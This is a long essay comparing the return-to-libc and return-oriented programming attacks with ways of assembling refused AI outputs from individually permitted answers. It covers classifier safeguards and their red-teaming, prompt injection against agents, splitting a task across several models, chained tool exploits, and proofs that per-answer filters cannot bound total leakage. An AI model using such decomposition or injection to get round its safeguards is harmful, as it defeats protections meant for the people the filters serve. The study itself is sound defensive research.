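# Return-to-libc and AI safety filters: can permitted behaviours be recombined into a refused result?

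## What return-to-libc does, and what a safety filter on an AI model does

Return-to-libc is an attack on ordinary software that uses a bug to make a running program call functions already in its memory, so the attacker doesn't need to add any code. These functions usually come from the C standard library, or libc, which programs written in the C language use for everyday jobs such as opening files, printing text or starting other programs. The attack became widely known in 1997 as a way around a protection that stopped computers from running code an intruder had inserted.

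Companies that run AI models face a problem that shares some features with return-to-libc. They block disallowed uses with safety filters, which are trained refusals or separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs. Somebody who cannot get a disallowed answer directly may try to assemble it from answers the filter allows. People disagree about how far the resemblance goes, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing in some detail what happens in each case.

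### The stack and the return address

A program consists largely of functions, stretches of code that each do one job and call on one another. For example, a function that prints an invoice might call a second function to add up the total. When the adding function ends, the processor has to get back to the exact place where it left the invoice function. Brown University's *Lecture 13*, a set of course notes from autumn 2025, explains that each call stores a return address, the position in memory of the caller's next instruction. When the called function ends, the processor reads that address and jumps to it, whatever it is.

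Return addresses are stored on the stack, a region of memory that holds the working data of every function in progress. The last item put on the stack is the first taken off, which suits functions that call other functions. The stack also holds buffers. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, Aleph One's November 1996 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, defines a buffer as a contiguous block of memory for several items of the same type, most commonly characters of text. That text often comes from outside the program, such as a name typed into a form or a message from the network. A stranger's input is therefore stored close to the addresses that determine what the computer does next.

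C raises no error by itself when a program writes past the end of a buffer, as CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of a Berkeley course textbook, points out. The programmer has to check the length, and programmers sometimes forget. If the text is too long, a function that copies it into a buffer without checking will continue past the end and overwrite whatever is next to it. This is called a buffer overflow. Aleph One demonstrated one by copying a long run of the letter A into a buffer with room for 16 characters. The extra letters overwrote the return address, the processor read four of them as an address, and the program crashed because it owned no memory there.

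An attacker who chooses the surplus text carefully can write a usable address there instead, and the processor will jump to it. *Low-Level Software Security by Example*, a 2010 handbook chapter by Erlingsson, Younan and Piessens, traces the technique to the 1988 Internet worm and somewhat earlier. The Blaster worm was still using it in 2003.

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, says that any such attacker has to take control of the program's path and then make the program do something the attacker wants. Overwriting the return address achieves the first. For the second, attackers usually tried to start a shell, a program that carries out whatever commands one types. If the target contained no code that would start one, Aleph One's answer was to put the necessary instructions in the overflowing text and point the return address back into the buffer. This worked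 because instructions and data are both bytes, and the processors of the time would run either.

### Non-executable memory and the way round it

Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything stored in areas meant for data. Legitimate programs rarely need to run anything from those areas, so defenders could forbid it with little disruption. The general form of this protection is called W^X, "write xor execute". As CS 161's *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities* describes it, the system marks each page of memory as writable or executable, never both. An attacker's input has to be stored in writable memory, so it cannot run. The overflow still happens and the return address still changes, but the attack fails when the processor reaches the first injected byte. Erlingsson and colleagues put the slowdown for most workloads at a few per cent at most and often close to zero.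 Programs that generate code while they run are an awkward exception.

Solar Designer (the pseudonym of Alexander Peslyak) wrote an early version for Linux that covered only the stack, and discussed it in *Non-executable stack patch*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list on 6 June 1997. Later versions covered more than the stack. Boneh's Stanford lecture slides, *Control Hijacking*, date the Windows version to 2004 and list the protection as deployed on all major operating systems.

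In the June message, Solar Designer called the patch "by no means a complete solution" and thought that returning into libc was probably the best way to defeat it, but admitted to not having tried this. Two months later, on 10 August, Solar Designer (1997) posted *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* to the security mailing list Bugtraq, with working attacks on two Linux programs and a fix.

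The attack begins as before, with an overflow that overwrites the return address. This time the new address is the start of a libc function that runs a command. On the machines in question, a function read its arguments (the values it works on, such as which command to run) from the stack near the return address, and the overflow has overwritten that part too. The function therefore runs the command the attacker put there. The processor allows this because libc has to be executable for programs to use it, and the attacker's text is only read as data, never executed.

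The attacker still needed a memory bug to take control of the program. Solar Designer advised readers to fix the bugs they knew about and treat the patch as an extra layer of protection against the ones they did not. The attacker also had to know the chosen function's address in memory, and most of the June message's defence of the patch rests on how hard that could be. The address depended on the exact version of libc and even on the version of the compiler that built it. Someone with an account on the machine could look it up, but a remote attacker had to guess. Solar Designer gave the example of a web page that attacks its visitors' browsers, where a wrong guess crashes the browser and the user may not return often enough for the attacker to guess correctly. Finally, memory had to contain a function worth calling. This was seldom an obstacle, because nearly every Unix program loads libc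 and, as Shacham notes, libc is full of routines an attacker can use. In principle, any other code in the program would also serve.

In the August repair, Solar Designer changed the patch so that the system loaded shared libraries at addresses containing a zero byte. A zero byte marks the end of text in C, and the usual copying routines stop when they meet one. An attacker who wrote such an address into the overflowing text would end the text there, and the arguments that had to follow would never reach the stack. Solar Designer concedes in the post that an attacker who could place the address exactly could still call a function that does enough harm without arguments.

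The repair makes the library awkward to reach but leaves every function in place. Erlingsson and colleagues explain that removing the dangerous functions is hard in practice because many programs share one copy of a library in memory. Removing functions for one program while others keep them would mean giving up that sharing and using much more memory. They favour making addresses unpredictable, which turns the June argument about guessing into a deliberate defence.

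The AI case resembles return-to-libc in the kind of thing the attacker contributes. Every instruction that runs during a return-to-libc attack came with the program or its libraries, sits where executable code belongs, and does what its author wrote it to do. Erlingsson and colleagues describe valid code running "in an unexpected order, or with unexpected data arguments", and the attacker supplies only the order and the arguments. A check on where each instruction came from will therefore pass them all. The result can still be something the program's writers never intended, because a library includes functions that the program itself never calls. A programmer who wrote nothing that starts a shell may reasonably but wrongly assume that the program cannot start one.

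*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) points out that the older attack also relied on the target's code, which makes the change of 1997 look smaller. The program's own copying loop overwrote the stack, and its own return instruction made the jump. The only code the attacker injected was the code that ran after the jump, and Solar Designer showed that an attacker could use existing code for that too.

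Defenders still adopted W^X because, according to Shacham, they considered return-to-libc a weaker attack than code injection. They thought it could only call functions one after another, without branching, and that library maintainers could remove the functions attackers favoured. His paper refuted both beliefs with return-oriented programming (ROP), which generalises return-to-libc by chaining gadgets, short runs of instructions already present in a program, instead of whole functions.

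### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what text comes next. At this stage, it will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one. It learns to refuse mostly through later training, part of what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call post-training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In outline, developers give the model many kinds of requests and reinforce the responses they want, so that it helps with most requests and declines some.

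Some developers start earlier, with the text a model is first trained on. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes "safety pretraining", in which developers filter that text, rewrite unsafe passages to put them in a safer context, and include examples that give the reasons for a refusal. The paper also describes circuit breaking, which acts on the internal patterns that appear when a model is about to produce unsafe content and can stop the model mid-answer.

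However a model is trained to refuse, the result is a learned tendency. The model contains no list of forbidden subjects that an engineer could read or correct, and the tendency may fail on requests that look unlike the training examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an October 2024 version of the company's model Claude on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past safeguards. With no protection beyond its own training, the model blocked 14% of them.

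The company's remedy was a pair of classifiers, separate models that only sort text into allowed and disallowed, with one checking the request and the other checking the answer. Anthropic first wrote a document, which it calls a constitution, setting out which classes of content to allow and which to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many example prompts and answers on both sides of the line. The company translated some of these into other languages or rewrote them in the style of known attacks, then trained the classifiers on all of them, along with harmless queries to keep false alarms down. The classifiers cut the success rate of the 10,000 prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38%, too small an increase to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000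 conversations.

The 4.4% applies to one fixed set of prompts, but people adapt their attempts. When Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week in February 2025, it withstood five days of attempts before four participants obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them using the same strategy for every question. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, though it would have in normal service, and it gave participants automatic feedback that a real attacker would not have.

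Such safeguards have since become common. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on and defences of AI systems, finds that modern models resist attacks well on their own and that further defences may add only marginal gains, which vary with the model and the attack. Anthropic's much larger gain came from testing a 2024 model against attacks chosen for their strength, so both findings can be true.

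The comparison with return-to-libc depends heavily on how much a filter evaluates at once. The simplest input classifier evaluates a single request, and the simplest output classifier evaluates a single answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor to Anthropic's system whose classifiers evaluate an output within its conversation, because attackers had found ways to make a harmful answer look harmless when read alone. These classifiers still don't evaluate anything outside that conversation. Anthropic also mentions possibly investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, but this would miss a user whose requests all pass.

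### Jailbreaks and agents

*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the word "jailbreak" to the practice of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device such as a phone, typically so that the owner can install unapproved software. For an AI model, a jailbreak is any way of getting it to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block.

Most familiar jailbreaks disguise a request that the filter is meant to block. The attacker wraps it in a fictional scenario, encodes it, or rewords it until the filter no longer recognises it. The filter has then made a mistake, and the natural remedy is better training on similar disguises. The closest counterpart among older software attacks is code injection, because the forbidden item itself gets past the defence. An attacker can instead combine only permitted behaviours, meaning responses that the model and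 its filters allow when each request stands alone. The filter may then judge every request correctly, so there may be no single verdict for better training to correct.

Agents, which are models that act through tools, complicate this further. Their permitted behaviours include actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, as well as answers. An agent usually works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. It therefore splits a task into steps and joins the results without a human doing either.

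Refusals that work in chat have also carried over poorly to agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports tests in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the same model was operating a web browser, asking directly, without an attack, worked 74% of the time, and a set of attacks worked every time. In another test it cites, a web agent went along with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model had refused when used on its own. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures should not be read as current rates, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the gap between agents and chatbots as an open problem in agent safety.

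*SoK* argues that a filter that checks only an agent's final reply gives a false sense of security. The reply can be safe even after an attacker has interfered with the agent's planning, memory or use of tools, because the attack is spread over steps that the filter doesn't check.

### The question

In a harmless example, a school provides an AI tutor and sets its filter to refuse to write a pupil's essay. The tutor may suggest outlines, show a good sample paragraph on a given point, and correct grammar. A pupil asks for an outline, then a sample paragraph for each heading, then corrections to the whole. The filter correctly allows each request under the school's rules, but the pupil ends up with an essay that the tutor would have refused to write.

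It is not clear what went wrong, or how badly. Perhaps the rule about sample paragraphs was too permissive. Perhaps the filter should have considered the whole session, though that would not have helped if the pupil had spread the requests over three evenings and two tutors. Or perhaps the pupil had to understand the subject to ask for the right paragraphs and put them in order, in which case the school got part of what it wanted.

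Let r₁, …, rₙ be the requests and a₁, …, aₙ the answers, and suppose that the filter allows every pair (rᵢ, aᵢ) taken alone. The model, an agent's loop, or the user then combines the answers into a result R. If the user combines them outside the system, R never passes through the filter. Let A be the set of results that the filter's designers meant to allow. If the filter works as intended, each answer belongs to A, but this does not guarantee that R does.

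If each request to an AI model passes its safety filter, does the combined result stay within what the filter's designers meant to allow? The corresponding guarantee failed with return-to-libc, where the processor ran only code it was permitted to run and the attacker still got a shell. For AI models the question is debatable, because an answer in English is a different kind of building block from a library function, and because much depends on who combines the answers and how much they already know.

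## The view that permitted parts can add up to a forbidden whole

On this view, the guarantee fails for AI models for the same reason that it failed for processors. A filter checks only individual answers, but what someone can build from them depends on how they fit together. The best precedent is return-oriented programming (ROP), which came in 2007, ten years after return-to-libc. It showed that defenders had badly underestimated how much an attacker could build from trusted code.

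### How return-oriented programming lifted the limits

Defenders had tolerated return-to-libc because it seemed unable to branch and because maintainers could remove the functions it relied on. Branching means choosing between actions according to a result, or repeating a step until a condition holds. Shacham mentions *system*, which runs a command, as a candidate for removal because attackers often used it and Unix background services seldom did.

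The gadgets that ROP uses instead of functions are often only two or three instructions long. Each ends in a return instruction, which sends the processor to the next address on the stack. An attacker who has filled the stack with addresses can run one gadget after another, using the list of addresses as a kind of program. The stack pointer, a small store inside the processor, marks the current place in the list. Some gadgets change it, which makes the processor skip ahead or go back. An attacker can make a conditional branch with a combination of gadgets that changes the stack pointer only when two numbers match.

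In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012) give a harmless demonstration. A chain of 381 short instruction sequences, all already in memory, made a vulnerable program generate ten random numbers, sort them and print the result. Sorting this way needs loops inside loops, which a straight-line chain of function calls cannot provide.

Removing code doesn't help much either, because nobody deliberately wrote many of the useful instructions. Shacham compares the machine code of Intel's x86 processors to English without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts at the right letter can recover the sentence, but the page also contains words the writer never intended. "Dress" is inside "address", and "head" runs across the join in "the address". x86 instructions vary in length and nothing marks where one begins, so a processor that starts one byte late reads different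 instructions. In Shacham's example, two instructions from an encryption function in libc turn into four others, the last of which is a return.

Such accidents are common because most random strings of bytes make valid x86 instructions. Shacham counted 5,483 bytes in libc's functions that a processor could read as a return, of which only 3,429 were real return instructions. A redesigned compiler could avoid the accidental returns, with some loss of speed, but an attacker could still start midway through an instruction that comes shortly before a real return.

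These findings led Shacham to the paper's central conjecture, that any sufficiently large body of x86 code will contain enough useful sequences for an attacker who controls the stack to make the program carry out any computation. The main evidence was a single version of libc. The conjecture also seemed to depend on the hidden instructions in x86 code. Code for MIPS, another family of processors, has none, because its instructions all have the same length and start at regular positions. But Roemer and colleagues later built a full set of gadgets for SPARC processors, whose instructions are just as regular. This showed that hidden instructions were convenient but unnecessary, and the group extended the conjecture to any large body of code on any processor.

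Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues (2008), in a conference talk also titled *Return-Oriented Programming*, described the result as arbitrary computation from "known-good" code. The general lesson in the 2012 paper is that keeping malicious code out of a system does not keep malicious computation out. This applies to W^X, and also to virus scanners and systems that run only code with an approved digital signature, because they all rely on telling good code from bad and a ROP attack runs only good code.

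Roemer and colleagues say that the full power of ROP matters only where nothing can change which parts of memory are executable, as on a voting machine or the iPhone. On most computers, a program can ask the system to make that change, so an attacker can use a short chain of existing code to make the request and then run injected code as before. The simpler techniques of 1997 to 2005 were already enough for this. If anything, this helps the argument about AI, because an attacker needs only parts that can build one particular thing, not parts that can build everything.

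### What carries over to AI models

Few authors argue about the comparison directly, so parts of this view come from work on related problems. Security researchers have named prompting techniques after ROP or cited it as an inspiration, for instance in the blog post *Activation-Oriented Programming* and in the papers *Hidden You Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (2024) and *PRISM* (2025). The general idea that safe parts can combine into something unsafe is much older. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) notes that it has been familiar in security for decades, and proves a version of it for AI agents.

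Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, come closest to a full argument for this view. They write a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. For the pupil with the AI tutor, the pieces are the outline, the sample paragraphs and the corrections, and S is the knowledge of which paragraph goes under which heading. The filter can ensure that every piece is permitted, but the user keeps S, and if the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can't compare the pieces. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole. In one of his stories, several robots, all forbidden to harm people, carry out innocent-looking tasks that together poison someone.

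The two old reasons for tolerating return-to-libc have counterparts here, and both look weak. One is that a developer might find the dangerous pieces and stop the model from supplying them, much as maintainers hoped to remove functions from libc. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that any text breaks down into smaller pieces and eventually into single letters, which a useful model has to produce. Many people also want much larger pieces for ordinary reasons, so blocking those would hurt them, just as banning sample paragraphs at the school would hurt pupils who learn from them.

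Branching is even less of an obstacle. The ROP attacker had to construct branches out of gadgets, but a person making requests can read each answer before choosing the next request. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) define an attacker who chooses each prompt, and the model to send it to, based on all the earlier requests and answers.

The single-letter example also shows a weakness in the argument, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who can ask for the letters of a text in the right order must already have the text. In general, the smaller the pieces, the more the attacker has to know to join them. ROP attackers also have to work out how to join the pieces, but they gain the use of a program running on someone else's computer, which knowledge alone would not give them. People who question a chatbot usually want knowledge,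 and how the pieces fit together may be most of what they don't know.

The reply is that the structure can come from somewhere else. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a user might get it from the model itself. Jones and colleagues used a weaker model that would attempt the forbidden task but could not complete it. The weaker model wrote related, harmless problems for a stronger model, then used the solutions as examples. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) studies a similar arrangement under the name "capability laundering". A model without safeguards asks a well-guarded model for help with the steps it cannot do, without revealing the goal, and combines the answers locally.

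Software attacks went through a similar change. Roemer and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to build one chain by hand, and about 15 minutes once they had written a compiler to do it. If a program can do the splitting and joining, the attacker's own knowledge matters less, but experiments are needed to show whether the program can join the parts well enough.

Shacham's thesis has a rough counterpart in Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They prove that a language model can carry out any computation if its output keeps going back into its input and the text can grow as long as necessary. They took a simple universal computer, defined by 1,857 rules for rewriting symbols, and searched for a prompt that made a version of Meta's Llama 4 follow every rule correctly. They set the model to choose the most likely next symbol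 every time, so that it always behaved in the same way. They argue that the remaining difficulty is "programmability", or how easily someone can find a suitable prompt.

As in ROP, small, dependable steps can be combined to perform any computation. But Lewandowski and colleagues get the same result from untrained models with random internal numbers, which contain no knowledge a developer would want to withhold. Their theorem is about computation, which is what an attacker on a computer needs. It doesn't show whether permitted answers contain enough knowledge to rebuild a forbidden one. The AI version of Shacham's thesis would be that any sufficiently capable model gives enough permitted answers for a determined user to assemble most of what it refuses. The theorem doesn't settle this claim, which depends on the particular model and subject.

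### The comparison item by item

The comparison has four main parts, and some hold up better than others.

| In return-to-libc | With an AI model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Library function | A tool that an agent may use, or an answer that a model may give | Close for tools, loose for answers |
| Chain of addresses | The plan for ordering and joining the parts | Close |
| Non-executable memory | Safety filter | Loose |
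| Control of the stack | Hostile text that redirects somebody else's agent, or simply being the user | Close for the redirected agent, loose for the user |

An agent's tool is like a library function in that it takes arguments, has a definite effect, and was provided for legitimate use. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) made what amounts to a gadget catalogue for agents. They ran automated searches through the documentation of a test environment and listed 335 basic actions, such as querying a database, posting a message or changing a file. Each entry records the types of input the action takes and output it gives. None of the actions is harmful in itself.

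Whether an action is harmful often depends on the arguments passed to it, as in the 1997 return-to-libc attack. A filter that allows a neutral action, such as adding a row to a database, may well refuse an instruction to add a backdated row to a security log. To test whether the parts of their tasks were innocuous, Kothamasu and colleagues showed them, one at a time and out of context, to three models trained to detect unsafe requests. Each model labelled about 97% of the parts benign.

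A written answer is less like a library function. It has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, it may be vague or wrong, and it has no fixed form that would make it fit the next answer. Fitting pieces together can be difficult in ROP too. Shacham complains that the sequences in libc have "haphazard interfaces", which makes combining them delicate, and Kothamasu and colleagues had to insert extra steps wherever one action's output was the wrong kind of input for the next. But a gadget does the same thing every time it runs, so an attacker who has made two gadgets fit can rely on them.

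The chain of addresses and the attacker's plan are the best match of the four. W^X doesn't block the chain, because the chain is only data, but the choice and order of its entries determine what the attack does. The structure S has the same role with an AI model. Kothamasu and colleagues found that stringing actions together at random produced incoherent tasks with no purpose, so they supplied the purpose by writing 101 plans by hand, then filled those in with actions from the catalogue.

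In a return-to-libc attack, the plan is a chain of addresses that has to be in the memory of the program under attack, where a defence could in principle inspect it. An AI user's plan may instead exist only in the user's head or on their computer.

Safety filters and non-executable memory (W^X) both assess one item at a time, which is the only similarity the argument needs. They differ in how they do it. W^X restricts execution according to where bytes are in memory, and the processor enforces this without error. A filter has to classify text by its meaning, and it sometimes blocks harmless text or allows harmful text. Using meaning does give the defender one advantage, because a filter could flag a harmless request that is unusual or resembles a step in something worse, while W^X takes no account of what an instruction is for.

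W^X also depends on a separation that language models lack. According to Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous string with no strict boundary between them, so "LLM inputs are also LLM commands". The paper reports that jailbreaks still exploited this confusion despite a defence OpenAI introduced in 2024, which ranks instructions by their source. Software attackers turned to existing code because the processor would no longer run new instructions, but anyone can give a model new instructions, and an attacker resorts to permitted parts only because a filter blocks the direct request for its content.

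The comparison depends most on who is attacking whom when it comes to control of the stack. Return-to-libc requires a bug that lets the attacker decide what runs next, whereas a chatbot's user decides that by typing the next request. This makes the AI attack much easier to begin, but also less of an attack in the traditional sense, since the user takes over nothing and receives only what the service provides.

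When the agent works for somebody else, the attacker can instead plant text in a web page or document that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow it. This is known as prompt injection. Williams-King and colleagues compare it directly to memory corruption, the family of attacks that includes the buffer overflow. In both, the attacker can write any valid input, and the system fails to separate the attacker's data from what controls its behaviour.

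### Where the parts come together

The parts can combine outside the system, inside one conversation, or in the world through an agent's actions. The argument differs in each case, and people who discuss "decomposition" (splitting a refused goal into permitted requests) do not always say which case they mean.

Jones and colleagues study users who combine the answers outside the system, where the filter can't check the result. They argue that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the difficult part to a leading model, which does it well and has no reason to refuse, and the easy part to a weaker model with few safeguards. A harmless example is a pupil who has a strict tutor explain the argument of a novel and then gets a cheap, unrestricted chatbot to turn the explanation into an essay.

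Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm without producing a malicious output. Their attacker does not bypass any safeguard on the leading model, so its developer has no jailbreak to fix. Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but this part of the argument does not depend on which models were used.

Combining permitted answers outside the system is probably the hardest kind of recombination for a filter to stop, but it is not much like return-to-libc. The attacker does the final assembly on their own computer, with their own permissions. No program does anything its owner did not want, except give answers that are useful to the wrong person. A library has much the same problem when it lends someone several books that are each harmless.

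In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, innocent-looking text within one conversation, and the model reassembles them and responds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains why Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers missed some of these attacks. The input classifier received only harmless-looking fragments, and the output classifier received only the reply, which attackers could have the model disguise. With the newer classifiers, Anthropic found that an attack often becomes detectable once the model starts to answer, because that is when the model combines the fragments.

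The fragments are reassembled inside the target, as in return-to-libc. But here the attacker supplies the fragments, whereas return-to-libc was designed to work without any code from the attacker, so this attack is closer to code injection in instalments. Once the model combines the fragments, they form a forbidden request, and if the attack works, the model gives a forbidden answer. A filter that reads the whole exchange therefore has forbidden content to detect, which it would not have if the user joined permitted answers somewhere else.

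The third place is the world outside the conversation, where an agent's tool calls have effects. Suppose an office gives its agent one tool that can read the private staff calendar but cannot send anything, and another that can send messages but cannot open the calendar. The agent uses the first tool to save a summary of the week in a shared folder, then uses the second to send the summary to everyone, including a colleague whose surprise party is on Thursday. The message reveals the party to that colleague, although neither tool exceeded its permissions.

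In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) study serious cases of this kind in agents that write and run software, and explicitly compare them to ROP. The tools in their tests never call one another and are connected only through what they leave behind, such as files, settings or the agent's record of the conversation. Five security scanners examined the tools one at a time and correctly flagged none of them, since none contained malicious code. Better scanning of single tools would therefore not have helped.

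*STAC* (2025) examines chains of tool calls in which harmless early calls prepare the context for a last call that carries out the attacker's goal. These chains are a less pure example of permitted parts adding up to a forbidden whole, because a check on the last call could in principle catch them.

An agent's tool calls resemble return-to-libc most closely of the three, especially when an outsider has redirected someone else's agent. The attacker supplies only text, which determines which tools run, in what order and on what data. The owner installed the tools, which have passed inspection and run with the owner's permissions. The tool calls produce the outcome directly, such as a deleted file or a sent message, so the attacker doesn't have to understand a set of answers and assemble them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, remarking that a tool, unlike a user, might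 combine permitted outputs into forbidden behaviour by itself.

A processor goes to the next address on the stack regardless of what the chain is for. The model that runs an agent, however, reads the results of each step before it chooses the next, so it has a chance to recognize where the steps are leading and stop.

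## What has been proved about filters that judge answers one at a time

A filter that reads one answer at a time has much less information than the model that runs an agent, which may detect where its steps are leading. Researchers have proved several limits on what such a filter can guarantee. Some of the proofs are about combining answers, the problem that return-to-libc is meant to illustrate. Others show that a filter can't always judge even a single answer correctly, which is a separate problem, though the two are often covered in the same papers.

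### What a single answer means

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues consider single answers before combinations. They define censorship as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set P, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They call censorship syntactic if P depends on the text's form, such as whether it contains a banned word, and semantic if P depends on its meaning. Filters that sort text by subject, like Anthropic's classifiers, are semantic.

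Semantic censorship is especially hard when the text is a computer program, because the meaning of a program is what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Separating programs that behave acceptably from those that don't is therefore an undecidable problem, which means no filter can allow every acceptable program and block all the others.

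Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a harmless example. A program goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and the problem was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. To approve the program permanently, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture. Watching the program run would catch any violation, but a million steps without one would not prove that the next step is safe.

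All this assumes that programs can run forever with unlimited memory. Real computers can't, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to them. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every such question decidable, but also that an always-correct checker must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. The rules may also leave a middle group of programs that a gatekeeper can either allow or refuse. It can then sometimes allow everything it must without allowing anything forbidden.

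Glukhov and colleagues have another argument about single answers that does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose two friends have agreed that "The kettle is on" means "The party is on Thursday". The two sentences then carry the same information, so a filter that has to keep the party secret should block both. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any code a user asks for, that the user may know a code the filter lacks, and that the filter checks only the output. Under these assumptions, any permitted sentence might stand for a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

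The conclusion is so drastic because the theorem requires the filter to block a sentence if anyone *might* be using it as code. A filter that also reads the request might detect that the user is asking for a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such filters. These would include Anthropic's newer classifiers, which read each output within its conversation.

### From permitted answers to a forbidden one

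Unlike the previous two arguments, Glukhov and colleagues' argument about combinations, which they call Mosaic Prompts, works even if the filter judges every answer correctly. It doesn't depend on undecidability, and it also applies to syntactic filters. It assumes that the user knows S, the structure that joins the permitted pieces, and which requests will produce those pieces. It also assumes that those requests pass the filter and that the filter has no access to the user's other conversations.

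If an output filter allows even two different replies, a user could in principle recover any text from the model one binary digit at a time, with one reply standing for 0 and the other for 1. This worst case requires a model that follows the user's instructions precisely and an input filter that lets those instructions through. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter could rule it out only by allowing the same reply to every prompt.

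They do describe a way to get a real guarantee, by approving a fixed list of requests and replies in advance and checking every combination. The model then becomes little more than a lookup table, and the checking soon becomes impractical as the list grows. With 1,000 approved replies, there are a billion ordered sequences of three.

Spera reduces the problem to three capabilities, the third of which is forbidden. Anyone who has the first two can reach the third, so two agents that each have one of them are safe alone but unsafe together. A map of which single capabilities lead to which others would not show this danger, because neither of the first two leads to the third without the other. Spera deliberately keeps the mathematics simple, since one counterexample is enough to show that checking components separately cannot guarantee the safety of the whole.

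### A number between 1 and 1,024

The same thing happens in a guessing game. A host has chosen a number between 1 and 1,024 and must not reveal it, but may truthfully answer yes-or-no questions. If the number is 700, a guest might ask whether it is above 512 (yes), above 768 (no), above 640 (yes), and so on. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so after ten answers only 700 is left.

Information theory uses bits to measure how much an answer reveals. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both replies were equally likely beforehand, and less on average if they weren't. Identifying one number out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten yes-or-no questions are therefore enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer.

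Suppose the host's rule is that no answer may reveal more than one bit. All ten answers obey the rule, and the guest still learns the number. A stricter rule only makes the guest take longer. If each answer can leak ε bits, k answers can leak kε bits, and the guest chooses k.

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) prove a general version of this for attacks on language models, showing that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each response leaks. In their tests on seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the text of the answers, and about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model gave to possible words. These attackers were trying to extract hidden or deleted text or to force forbidden replies, so the figures don't show how many permitted answers someone would need to combine.

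The host's rule has another weakness, because the effect of an answer depends on what the guest already knows. If a newcomer asks whether the number is above 699, a yes leaves 325 possibilities. After the first nine questions in the example, the guest knows that the number is either 699 or 700, so the same yes shows that it is 700. A host who keeps no record cannot tell the two guests apart.

The guest can ask the questions in any order, because the secret number minus one can be written as ten binary digits and each question can be about one digit. Ten guests could also ask one question each and combine their answers afterwards. A host who remembers every guest would still have to work out that the ten were cooperating.

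### What a limit on the total would cost

A host who can keep count might stop after five answers, which would leave at least 32 possibilities if the guest had halved the range each time. But a guest with six innocent questions would then get only five answered, and two guests working together could still get ten answers. A host who can't keep count has to ration every answer without knowing how many questions will follow.

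Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, work out what rationing would cost. They distinguish attackers who try to force a forbidden output from "inferential adversaries", who try to learn something forbidden from outputs that may all be permitted. The first sort either succeeds or fails, but an inferential adversary can succeed by degrees. If p is the attacker's confidence in the forbidden answer before the exchange and q is the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

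q × log(q / p).

Gains in confidence are weighted by q because some matter more than others. Increases from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first scores a hundred times as much.

The first theorem shows that if no single answer can leak more than ε, the expected leakage over k answers is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero for the truthful host, because the secret number fully determines each answer.

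The extra term can also account for the entire leak. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 1,024. The host picks a random number from the same range and tells it to one guest, then tells another guest the sum of that number and the secret, wrapping back to 1 after 1,024. Neither guest has learned anything about the secret, but together they can find it by subtraction. The two answers leak ten bits together although each leaks none alone, so even a per-answer limit of zero does not limit the total unless the answers are suitably independent.

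Glukhov and colleagues then describe a filter that keeps to a chosen limit, ε. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, where t is ε divided by the most any answer could leak. In the number game an answer can leak at most one bit, which gives the following figures for a guest who keeps halving the range.
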